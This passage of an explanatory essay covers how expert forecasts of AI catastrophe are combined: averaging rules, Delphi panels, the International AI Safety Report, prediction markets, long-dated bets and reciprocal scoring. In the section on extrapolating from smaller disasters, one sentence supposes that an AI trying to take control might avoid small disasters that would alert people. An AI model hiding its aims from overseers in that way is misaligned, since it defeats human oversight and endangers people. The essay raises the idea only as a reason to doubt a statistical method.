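|---|---|---|
| Mean | 53% | 36% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | 15% |

The statistician Albert Madansky called rules that pass this test "externally Bayesian". *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) identifies all such rules and the conditions under which the group's opinion must be proportional to a geometric average. Extremized forecasts fail the test because the group overreacts to public news. With a power of 1.5, news that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies the pooled odds by about 32 if forecasters update before pooling. On a single yes-or-no question, the median of an odd number of forecasts also passes, because an update that everyone agrees on doesn't change who is in the middle.

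This test is open to dispute. The incident was ten times as likely given a catastrophe as without one, so the concerned forecaster gave it a higher probability than the skeptic did and deserves more credit. Starting from equal weights, the skeptic's weight should fall to about 27% and the concerned forecaster's should rise to about 73%. Updating the forecasts and then taking their mean with these new weights gives 53%, the same as pooling first. The mean therefore passes the test if the weights are updated too. The geometric mean of odds passes with fixed weights, so it gives no extra weight to the forecaster who better predicted the incident.

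The test also assumes that everyone agrees on how strong the new evidence is. People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about that too, and then none of these results applies.

### Which average should a decision-maker use?

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who put an event at 1% and 10%, and a listener who doesn't know which to trust. The mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. As its title suggests, the essay argues for averaging the probabilities.

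The case for the mean is strongest when money is at stake. Suppose a government could remove the risk of an AI catastrophe at a cost equal to 5% of what the catastrophe would destroy, and it thinks the median skeptic and the median concerned participant are equally likely to be right. Its expected loss from doing nothing is the mean of their forecasts, 0.12% and 20%, or about 10% of what the catastrophe would destroy, so it should pay. If it used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 1.7%, it would wrongly decline to pay, given its own assumptions.

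The geometric mean of odds also lets one very confident forecaster largely determine the result. If the skeptic's forecast fell from 0.12% to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would barely change, while the geometric figure would drop from 1.7% to 0.0016%. Defenders of the rule reply that a well-calibrated forecaster wouldn't give one in a billion without very strong evidence, and that the arithmetic mean wastes that evidence. This is a good reply when one forecaster may have inside information, but it is much less persuasive for AI catastrophe, where a tiny probability more likely reflects a person's general outlook than private information.

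Averaging probabilities doesn't always give the right expected value, however. Suppose two experts put a dam's annual chance of failure at 20% and 0.1%, and its owner wants to know how long it will last. Their forecasts imply average lifetimes of 5 and 1,000 years, so if each is equally likely to be right, the expected lifetime is about 500 years. Averaging the probabilities first gives 10 years, and using the geometric mean of odds gives 64. The safest procedure is to work out the consequences under each forecast and average those instead of the probabilities.

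Combining the two averaging rules seems a reasonable way to get a single figure for AI catastrophe. Members of the same camp look at similar evidence in a similar way, so their differences are partly noise, and the geometric mean of odds suits them. It gives 0.06% for the skeptics and 19% for the concerned group. The two camps hold rival views of how the world works, so a decision-maker who doesn't know which is right should take the arithmetic mean of those two figures, which is 9.8%. This still assumes that the camps deserve equal weight, and the panel's even split doesn't justify that assumption, because the organisers chose equal numbers.

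### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, objects to using a single number for AI risk at all. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn argues that a probability mixes up randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance matters far more for AI.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. From these, you might estimate the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know of a star on only one of the six faces, so your "Belief" in a star is 1/6. You know that two faces are blank, so up to four could have stars, and the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, is the share of faces you haven't seen.

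Lohn suggests describing an expert's view of AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. To get a probability, Lohn divides the first number by the sum of the first two. An expert who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], which leaves no room for ignorance. The same 25% could also come from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], in which case the expert has almost no evidence either way and the Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.997. A minister would want to know which of these views the expert holds, and the 25% alone doesn't show it.

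The two camps of 2023 could have the same Belief. A skeptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] arrives at 0.1%, and a concerned researcher with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] arrives at 25%. They would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, and thinks the real groups' arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed.

The example depends on Lohn's formula for turning the three numbers into a probability, which leaves out the third, ignorance. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give the same two people probabilities of 25% and 50%, and most of the 250-fold gap would disappear. That isn't necessarily a point against Lohn, because it shows how much a stated probability depends on how a person treats what they don't know. But it makes inferring people's beliefs from their published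 forecasts risky.

Combining experts' views is no easier in this system. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's weight represents ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%, because neither has evidence against it and their separate reasons for worry reinforce each other. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.03 (0.15 × 0.20) and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.68 (0.85 × 0.80). The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the other weights, giving a Belief of 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, giving a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

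Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a version of geometric pooling, partly because it is externally Bayesian. In a footnote, Lohn takes this to mean that the order of combining the experts makes no difference, but the property that Genest and colleagues studied concerns whether one pools before or after updating.

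Lohn concedes that the different rules can give strange results, and that people have had more practice estimating probabilities than estimating Belief. The practical proposal is only that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Both questions are easy to ask, and the answers would be useful even to someone who never calculates a Plausibility.

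Elkin and Pettigrew discuss another alternative, in which the group's opinion is a range. If one person says 20% and another 40%, the group's opinion is the interval from 20% to 40%. For the 22 participants this would be 0.0001% to 55%, which shows the size of the disagreement but depends only on the lowest and highest forecasts. The interval also leaves out the reasons for the forecasts. Alice and Bob would get the same interval as Carol and Dan, 1% to 40%, so an organiser would still have to ask them about C to tell the two disputes apart.

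## Does a Delphi panel find agreement or create it?

All the pooling rules above combine people's forecasts without changing them. On a Delphi panel, experts can revise their forecasts before anyone combines them. If the forecasts move closer together, the experts may have learned from each other, or they may only have shifted towards the majority view.

RAND, an American think tank that worked mainly for the military, developed the Delphi method from the late 1940s. In an early experiment, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The highest estimate was 100 times the lowest in the first round and about twice the lowest in the last. Nobody knew the right number, so the convergence alone couldn't show whether the experts had got closer to it.

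### How a Delphi study works

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The categories come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

The organisers first choose a panel. Saeri and colleagues accepted people with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. They emailed some candidates, asked them to suggest colleagues, and let others nominate themselves. They looked for a mix of professions, regions and employers, but not of views on how large the risk is.

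The experts then answer alone, so that nobody defers to a famous colleague. In September 2025 each panellist spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible those groups were for dealing with it. They could add their reasons.

In October and again in November, the organisers sent panellists charts of everyone's ratings and the written comments without names, and panellists could revise their ratings. Because the experts never meet, they depend on the organiser for what they learn about each other, which is why OTexts' *The Delphi method* stresses the need for a good facilitator. In this study an AI system summarised the comments, though experts could also read the comments themselves. On the risk that AI pursues its own goals,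 the summary described a split between people who thought harm unlikely but possibly "rapidly catastrophic" and people who found it implausible with current systems. The organisers filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

Finally, the organisers have to decide when to stop. According to *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025), a software research paper, they can stop when the panel agrees, when answers stop changing, or after a fixed number of rounds. Saeri and colleagues fixed the number at three. Holey, Feeley and colleagues, in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, note that the choice is often subjective. Stopping when answers settle seems the better rule for a disputed subject, because it allows for a stable split, whereas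 an organiser who stops only at agreement keeps questioning the dissenters until they give in or leave.

### What counts as consensus

Delphi studies have no standard threshold for consensus. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a guideline for studies of publication data, used 80% agreement and notes that 75% is common. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a study of European AI policy, classified consensus as high, medium or low.

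The choice matters. Suppose 20 experts rate a government's responsibility for a risk on a scale of 1 to 5. Three answer 1, six answer 4 and eleven answer 5.

| Study | Rule | Do the 20 experts agree? |
|---|---|---|
| *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* | 80% on the same side | Yes, 85% chose 4 or 5 |
| *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* | Middle half of answers within one point, standard deviation at most 1.5 | Yes, the middle half runs from 4 to 5 and the deviation is 1.4 |
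| Ojanen and colleagues | Over 80% high, over 70% medium, over 60% low | Yes, high |
| Saeri and colleagues | 90% within one point of the median, over 60% exactly on it | No, 85% and 55% |

Under three of the four rules, the panel would count as having reached consensus even though three people gave the lowest possible rating. If only those three had studied the question, reporting a consensus would hide the panel's most useful answers.

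In the bibliometrics study, the panel did not rate an item again if it reached the threshold in the first round. This saves effort. However, later rounds can add agreed items but can't remove any, even after panelists read a good objection.

### More accurate, or only closer together?

If everyone on a panel of 21 moves halfway towards the median after each round, then after two revisions the spread is a quarter of what it was, but the median has not moved, so the group's answer is no more accurate. For the median to change, somebody has to cross it, and wanting to be near the middle gives no one a reason to do that. An organiser looking for evidence of learning should therefore check whether the median moved and why, rather than whether the spread shrank.

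RAND tested Delphi panels in the 1960s with factual questions whose answers the researchers knew. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the group's estimate more accurate. People changed their answers more the further they were from the group's median, and also the further they were from the truth, presumably because those who were badly wrong were less sure of themselves. Panellists can't partly remember the right answer about AI catastrophe in 2100, so distance from the truth should affect their answers much less, but there is no reason to expect the median to have less influence.

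In the experiments that Rowe and Wright reviewed in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Delphi groups beat the combined answers of people who never interacted in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures, and they warned that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original idea. These results are decent evidence that Delphi improves on a plain average when a question has a checkable answer, but much weaker evidence that it does so for questions about long-range risk.

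Anonymity doesn't remove all social pressure. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue from research in social psychology that panellists may take a confident tone as a sign of status, whether or not the confident person knows more, and that the majority view still has a strong influence. In RAND's own 1974 critical assessment of the method, Harold Sackman urged institutions to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it.

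A panel can also reach consensus without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 70 of 100 experts agree with a statement and the threshold for consensus is 75%. If ten of the 30 dissenters get tired of defending themselves and drop out, 70 of the remaining 90 agree, which is 78%, and the organiser can report a consensus. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 58 of the 272 experts did not finish all three rounds. They may simply have been busy. The data are public, so anyone could check whether the people who left had given unusual answers in the first round.

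### What panels on AI have agreed about

Saeri and colleagues found the most agreement about who is exposed to AI risks and who should deal with them. Their experts rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the cases in which the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those in which it was "moderately vulnerable".

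Some of that contrast may come from the arithmetic of the rule. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that more than half of the panel answered 5, so the requirement that over 60% choose the median is almost met already. (The study's supplement gives the figure as 50%, which would always be met.) A median of 3 is possible even if hardly anyone answers 3, because the panel could be split between 2 and 4. The study's chart captions omit this requirement and mention only that 90% must be within one point of the median. That version makes consensus easier to reach at 3 than at 5, because answers of 2, 3 and 4 all count towards a median of 3, while only 4 and 5 count towards a median of 5. The finding is impressive if the researchers used the shorter rule, but much less so if they used the full one.

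They applied no consensus rule to the severity of harm and reported averages instead. The mean chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was 21.5% from AI with dangerous capabilities and about 17% from AI that pursues its own goals. The mean was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. "Catastrophe" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A bad cyberattack could qualify, so these figures are weak evidence about the chance of existential catastrophe.

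These figures are also means, which a worried minority can raise well above the typical answer, as happened in the AI Impacts survey. The 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the mean, not the range of expert opinion. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply over how much probability to put on catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI. When all 272 picked their three greatest concerns, the most popular choice, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%.

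Saeri and colleagues separate two kinds of disagreement in their results. Better evidence could in principle settle disagreements over which groups are vulnerable. People who differ over who is responsible often hold different views about blame and liability, which more data won't settle. The paper describes these as disagreements that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves", and suggests adversarial collaboration as a next step.

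The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Neither this panel nor the two smaller ones described below deliberately recruited both skeptics and concerned people. If most panelists start out concerned, the median answer will reflect that, and the feedback will pull the few skeptics towards it.

### Variants that keep dissent visible

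In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi for questions that have no single correct answer. Its organisers recruit people with different interests to bring out the full range of positions and the assumptions behind them, and don't aim for agreement.

Ojanen and colleagues ran a Delphi panel in mid-2024 on how Europe should govern AI. They invited 203 policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and people in industry. Of these, 29 took part, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second, with 12 answering both times. For many proposals, they asked how likely the policy was as well as how desirable. Panellists often thought the policies they most wanted, such as giving citizens a larger say, were unlikely, which a survey that asked only about support would have missed. The panel agreed that whether European rules stay useful as AI changes will depend more on enforcement than on technical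 details. Several panellists said they worried more about harms in the near and medium term than about existential risk, but the panel had two members from industry and none recruited for their views on extinction, so we can't infer from it how common that attitude is.

In practice the study was closer to two linked surveys than to a Delphi panel, because the organisers did not show participants the full first-round results and they let new people join for the second round. This kept participants from being pressured into conforming, but also from learning much from each other's arguments.

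The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") keeps the exchange of arguments. Each expert studies the evidence and privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. The group then discusses the estimates, mainly to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and each expert privately gives a final answer. The organisers combine these answers with a formula, so nobody has to agree. Writing down reasons before the discussion makes it harder for experts to adopt the group's view without noticing.

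Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the protocol on one step of a cyberattack. They told experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI help, then showed them five hacking problems of increasing difficulty. For each problem, the experts estimated what the chance would be if an AI model could solve problems up to that level. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest problems.

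The experts' opinions still differed widely after the discussion. Of the twenty people invited, seven answered every question. The researchers dropped the responses of two experts who had misread the question. This is a good argument for discussion, because in an ordinary survey those misreadings would have looked like real disagreement about AI.

The protocol takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied it to complete attack scenarios, and a single scenario required at least two rounds and 50 estimates from each expert, with a range and a reason for each estimate. That can take weeks or months. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore adds a panel of experts simulated by language models. This takes less work, but simulated experts who all come from one model would share most of its errors.

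### Consensus by drafting

Governments more often get expert consensus as a document than as a rating. The main example for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which followed a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, says in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the report. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but for the AI report they only nominate advisers. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists, the advisory panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups comment on drafts. The writers adopt the comments they think appropriate, and Bengio has final responsibility.

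The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reports disagreement about whether people might lose control of AI instead of settling on one view. Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to "merit attention due to their high potential severity". The report traces the disagreement to three questions: what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy them.

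This is more honest than an average, but it doesn't show how many experts are on each side or what probabilities they have in mind. The IPCC at least ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. The skeptics of 2023 who called a 1% risk high would belong in the same group as researchers who put it at 25%, because both think the danger merits attention. The three questions are the three conditions that loss of control requires, so any two people who disagree about its likelihood must disagree about at least one of them. The list doesn't identify which one matters most.

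The discussion of jobs is better. It explains that economists' forecasts differ partly because some assume that AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people. Economists also disagree about whether new kinds of work will appear. These claims are specific enough to track over the next few years.

The report's defenders value it for including these disagreements. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* describes it as showing a broad range of expert views. *2025 AI Safety Report*, by the New Zealand academic Ali Knott, highlights the 2025 edition's statement that experts disagree about AI progress "even in the coming months and years". The contributors include people on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of probability estimates, worked on the 2025 edition, according to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute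 to Global Report on AI Safety*. Both also contributed in 2026, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have long warned about loss of control.

How much the chair's opinion affects the text is an open question. The report states that it doesn't necessarily represent the chair's views. In an interview at its launch, Bengio said that people "can't be in total denial" about risks such as AI deception now that evidence is appearing (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The report is more restrained, and says that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control.

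The 2026 edition's choice of topics may affect readers more than its wording. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves bias, privacy and environmental damage to other assessments. Yet the panel of Saeri and colleagues gave five risks, including environmental harm, more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even after sensible precautions. People who think present harms deserve more attention than future ones disagree with the concerned camp about priorities, and a report confined to frontier risks has little room for that argument.

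Governments disagree about the exercise too. The United States is not on the list of countries that nominated advisers for 2026. Bengio has said that American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to its content or were withdrawing from international agreements in general.

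## Can a prediction market price the risk of extinction?

Traders in a prediction market can earn money by being right, while Delphi panellists usually cannot. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens. Anyone who thinks the price is too low or too high can hope to profit by trading until it matches their view. People read a price of 30 cents on a $1 contract as a forecast of 30%.

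### How trading turns beliefs into a price

A standard derivation explains why that reading makes sense. Suppose a contract costs m dollars and pays $1 if the event happens. A trader has wealth w, thinks the event has probability p, and buys q contracts (a negative q means selling). If the event happens, the trader ends up with w + q(1 − m), and otherwise with w − qm. Assume that every trader wants to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which means choosing the q that maximises

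p × ln(w + q(1 − m)) + (1 − p) × ln(w − qm)

People who bet this way are called Kelly bettors, and over a long series of bets their wealth grows faster than anyone else's. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q = w(p − m) / (m(1 − m))

So traders buy if they think the event is likelier than the price implies, and sell if they think it less likely. Richer traders trade more. Every contract bought has a seller, so the q's of all traders must add up to zero. Since m is the same for everyone, that happens only when

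m = (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The price is the mean of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) derives this result in two ways. If all traders have equal wealth, the price is the simple average of their beliefs, as *Condorcet Markets* (2023) also notes.

If two traders, one from each of the 2023 camps, have $1,000 each and hold their camp's final median forecast of 0.12% or 20%, the price settles at 10.06 cents. This gives a market forecast of 10%, which neither trader believes. The concerned trader buys about 1,100 contracts for $111, and the skeptic, who sells them, stands to lose $988.

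That forecast also depends on the traders' wealth and willingness to take risks, which have nothing to do with AI. If the skeptic were nine times as rich as the concerned trader, the price would be 2.1%. If they were equally rich but the skeptic were nervous about risking $988 and bet only a tenth of the amount given by the formula, the price would be 18%.

Such a market is therefore another way to compute the mean, weighted by each trader's money. Its advantage is that the weights change as traders turn out to be right or wrong. If the event doesn't happen, the skeptic ends up with $1,111 and the concerned trader with $889, so the same two beliefs would produce a price of 9.0% in the next market on a similar question. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that wealth shifts between traders exactly as Bayes' rule would shift an observer's trust in them, and that over many markets the price does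 almost as well as the best trader's forecasts. Extinction can't provide that series of markets, because no one would be left to trade after it happened.

### Two reasons the price would mean little

The derivation assumes that traders want money whether or not the event happens. If everyone is dead, a winning contract is worthless, so the first term in the trader's sum disappears and leaves

(1 − p) × ln(w − qm)

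A trader's expected benefit from selling contracts that pay out on extinction is largest when they sell as many as possible, whatever probability p they assign to extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely should sell as many as someone who thinks it is 0.1% likely, because both profit in the only worlds where they can spend money. If everyone sells, the price falls towards zero and doesn't reflect anyone's beliefs about the risk. A contract on a lesser disaster, such as the death of 60% of humanity, would leave some winners alive, but they would still need a working exchange and a currency.

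The other obstacle is the long wait for payment. Suppose some winners could collect in 2100, which is 74 years away. At a real interest rate of 5%, a dollar invested today would grow to about $37 by then, so a guaranteed dollar in 2100 is worth 2.7 cents now. A dollar with a 20% chance of being paid is worth about half a cent. The median skeptic would value the same contract at 0.003 cents. The two camps' forecasts differ by a factor of 167, but their valuations of the contract differ by only about half a cent.

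Traders also have little reason to correct a price that is too high. Suppose the contract trades at 20 cents and you are sure that humanity will survive. You can bet against extinction by paying 80 cents now for a dollar in 2100, a return of 0.3% a year. Almost any other investment would do better, so the price could stay at 20 cents for decades even if every trader thought it far too high.

An exchange could fix this by paying interest on the money traders have tied up. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* (2026) mentions a 4% annual rate in connection with bets on the 2028 presidential election at Polymarket, an exchange where people trade with real money. But interest would not help people who bet on extinction, because they would be dead if they won.

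### Paying the pessimist first

One way around the payout problem is to pay the concerned party in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers the danger fanciful, gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The published terms (Caplan, 2017) favor Caplan because he wins if any biological humans are still walking on the Earth's surface. Yudkowsky would therefore have to pay even after an AI takeover that left people alive.

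At first sight the bet reveals something about beliefs. Let d be the probability of doom before the deadline, T the number of years until then, R the repayment for each dollar received, and r the real rate at which someone discounts the future. Taking the money is worthwhile if

(1 − d) × R < (1 + r)^T

With R = 2, T = 13 and r = 2%, that is true for anyone who puts doom at more than about 35%.

A bank loan is the same bet on better terms. In a comment under Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Someone who borrowed $100 from a bank at 2% real interest would owe $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and would also owe nothing if everyone were dead. Someone certain of doom should therefore borrow from a bank before betting with Caplan. Caplan more or less concedes this,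 calling it primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

Yudkowsky also warned against reading much into it. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had a perfect record. His idea, partly a joke, was to get Caplan's winning streak on the side of the world's survival.

A second bet is more informative. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will repay $500 plus inflation if the world survives until 2030. Doubling the money in under four years implies a real interest rate of at least 19%, which is harder to explain as ordinary borrowing. By the formula above, with r still at 2%, Colbourn should accept only if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 at about 46% or more. He probably does, since *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end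 of 2027* quotes him as expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people in all areas, within five years, and as putting the chance of doom at about 90% if it arrives. His opponent in that earlier bet put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million.

Still, bets like these show only whether each person's estimate of the risk is above or below a threshold. Colbourn would have taken Caplan's offer whether he put the risk at 50% or 99%, and Caplan would have made it whether he put the risk at 1% or one in a billion. People may also bet for reasons other than profit. The €10,000 went in advance to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and someone who thinks that money could help save the world this year may accept terrible terms to get it.

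Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who was borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, which he thinks they would do if they took their own view seriously. This argument has some force against people who expect the end by 2030, but almost none against the concerned camp of 2023. A 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.3% a year, so a lender could cancel the advantage of dying in debt by charging 0.3 percentage points more interest.

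### Betting on something else

If nobody can settle a bet on extinction, people can bet on a related question that will be settled in their lifetimes. Caplan has such a bet with Holden Karnofsky, whose essays were on the skeptics' reading list in 2023. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically by the end of 2044, for example if real world output reaches at least four times an earlier level. Whoever wins can expect to collect. But Karnofsky wins whether the change is wonderful or terrible, so the bet measures how much AI will transform the world, not how dangerous that will be. Most of the skeptics and the concerned camp of 2023 already agreed that very powerful AI was coming.

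A forum user who writes as Scrooge McDuck proposes running markets on smaller disasters instead and extrapolating to extinction. Death tolls from wars and plagues roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of a toll above x is proportional to x raised to some negative power. Suppose a market gave a 10% chance to an AI disaster that killed at least a million people. If the power is −0.5, the chance of one that killed all eight billion is 0.11%, close to the median skeptic's forecast. If it is −0.25, the chance is 1.1%. No one knows the power for AI disasters, since there have been none of that size. The concerned camp also has a reason to doubt that a smooth curve applies at all, because an AI system trying to take control might avoid small disasters that would alert people to it.

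In a conditional market, traders bet on catastrophe given some earlier event, and the exchange cancels all the bets and returns the money if that event doesn't happen. In the earlier example of an AI-driven economic boom, Alice and Bob's prices would differ widely with and without the boom, while Carol and Dan's would differ much less, so an observer could tell that the boom matters much more to Alice and Bob's dispute.

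Conditional prices are easy to misread as claims about causes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) gives the example of mask mandates. Governments impose mandates when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still expect more deaths in a year with a mandate than in a year without one. Similarly, market prices might imply a higher risk of catastrophe if governments halt the training of powerful AI than if they don't. Governments would probably order a halt only after a bad scare, so the higher price would not be evidence against halting.

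Conditional markets on Manifold, where people trade mostly in play money, let traders bet on whether AI will cut humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by the end of the century, given that some earlier event does or doesn't happen. In May 2026 the price was 13% if revenue from deep learning doubled every two years until 2030 and 5% if it didn't, which implies an overall probability between 5% and 13%. The price was 45% if someone shut down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 and 13% if nobody did, which implies an overall probability between 13% and 45%. Both can be true only if the overall probability is 13%, revenue is certain to keep doubling, and there is no chance of such a shutdown. In a busy market, traders would have made money by removing that inconsistency, but this one had only two traders.

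### Paying people to predict each other

Karger and colleagues propose paying forecasters without using the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, organisers recruit forecasters with good records, split them into separate teams, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and aim for the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same. Because nobody has to observe what happens, the method can cover questions that no market could settle, such as what a mask mandate would have done if a government had imposed it at once with everything else unchanged.

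Other patterns of behaviour would also be stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who each win a prize if all three give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. If they all write 0 without doing any work, none of them gains by changing their answer. The researchers propose including at least one person whom the others know to be conscientious, so that the others have to do the work to match that person's estimate.

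The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021, who forecast things like COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather a few weeks ahead. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first could win prizes for accuracy, the second could win prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third knew their answers would not be scored. The median error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than accuracy prizes (−0.51 against −0.61). People in the two prize groups spent similar amounts of time on the task.

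This is good evidence that predicting a skilled panel can motivate people as well as predicting the world does. But nobody in that experiment had much reason to think that superforecasters were wrong about next month's oil price. The concerned camp does think they are wrong about AI risk, which makes the charge of conformity serious. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters care about both being right and winning the prize, so each reports a weighted average of their own estimate and the answer they expect from others. A forecaster who believes 20% and expects the others to say 0.12% will report 10% if being right and winning the prize matter equally, and 2.1% if the prize matters nine times as much. The larger the prize, the more the reports reflect what forecasters expect others to say instead of what they believe themselves.

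Karger and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that forecasters with strong records have no reason to expect bias from each other. This reply works when both sides accept the records as relevant, but people who disagree about AI in 2100 also disagree about whether a record on elections and oil prices carries over. In a second study, two teams of a dozen top forecasters gave similar predictions of how 13 COVID-19 policies would affect American deaths, but the method rewards convergence. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range risks, as a supplement to ordinary scores on questions that people can check.

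### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply the same idea to a sequence of forecasters. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast there is a fixed chance that the market ends, so with a chance of 5%, the average market would have 20 forecasts. The last forecast then takes the place of the truth. The final few people receive a flat fee, because they are too close to the end for the scoring to keep them honest. Everyone else earns money according to how much closer to the last forecast they moved the market. If the last forecast is r, the payment for changing the market's forecast from a to b is

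r × ln(b/a) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

Suppose the previous person said 10%, you say 15%, and each unit is worth $100. You earn $3.54 if the last person says 20% and lose $3.40 if the last person says 5%. People who repeat the previous forecast earn nothing, which removes the temptation lazy forecasters face under reciprocal scoring.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is each person's best policy if they expect everyone else to be honest. The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same prior probability, that everyone knows this, and that each person's private evidence is independent of the others' given the truth. The two camps on AI risk may not meet these conditions, because they appear to start from very different priors and to read many of the same essays. A skeptic who expects a concerned forecaster to report last has a reason to report a higher probability than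 they believe. Srinivasan and colleagues also report that tests of related mechanisms have had mixed results.

An ordinary market that settles at its own closing price would be worse. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble with no fundamental value, since a contract is worth only what traders think other traders will pay. It describes researchers who ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, then paid traders according to the final prices because the replications took too long. The market's predictions were correct for 75% of the outcomes, but the traders had expected to be paid based on the real results, so this is no evidence that a market would work if traders knew it would settle at its own closing price.

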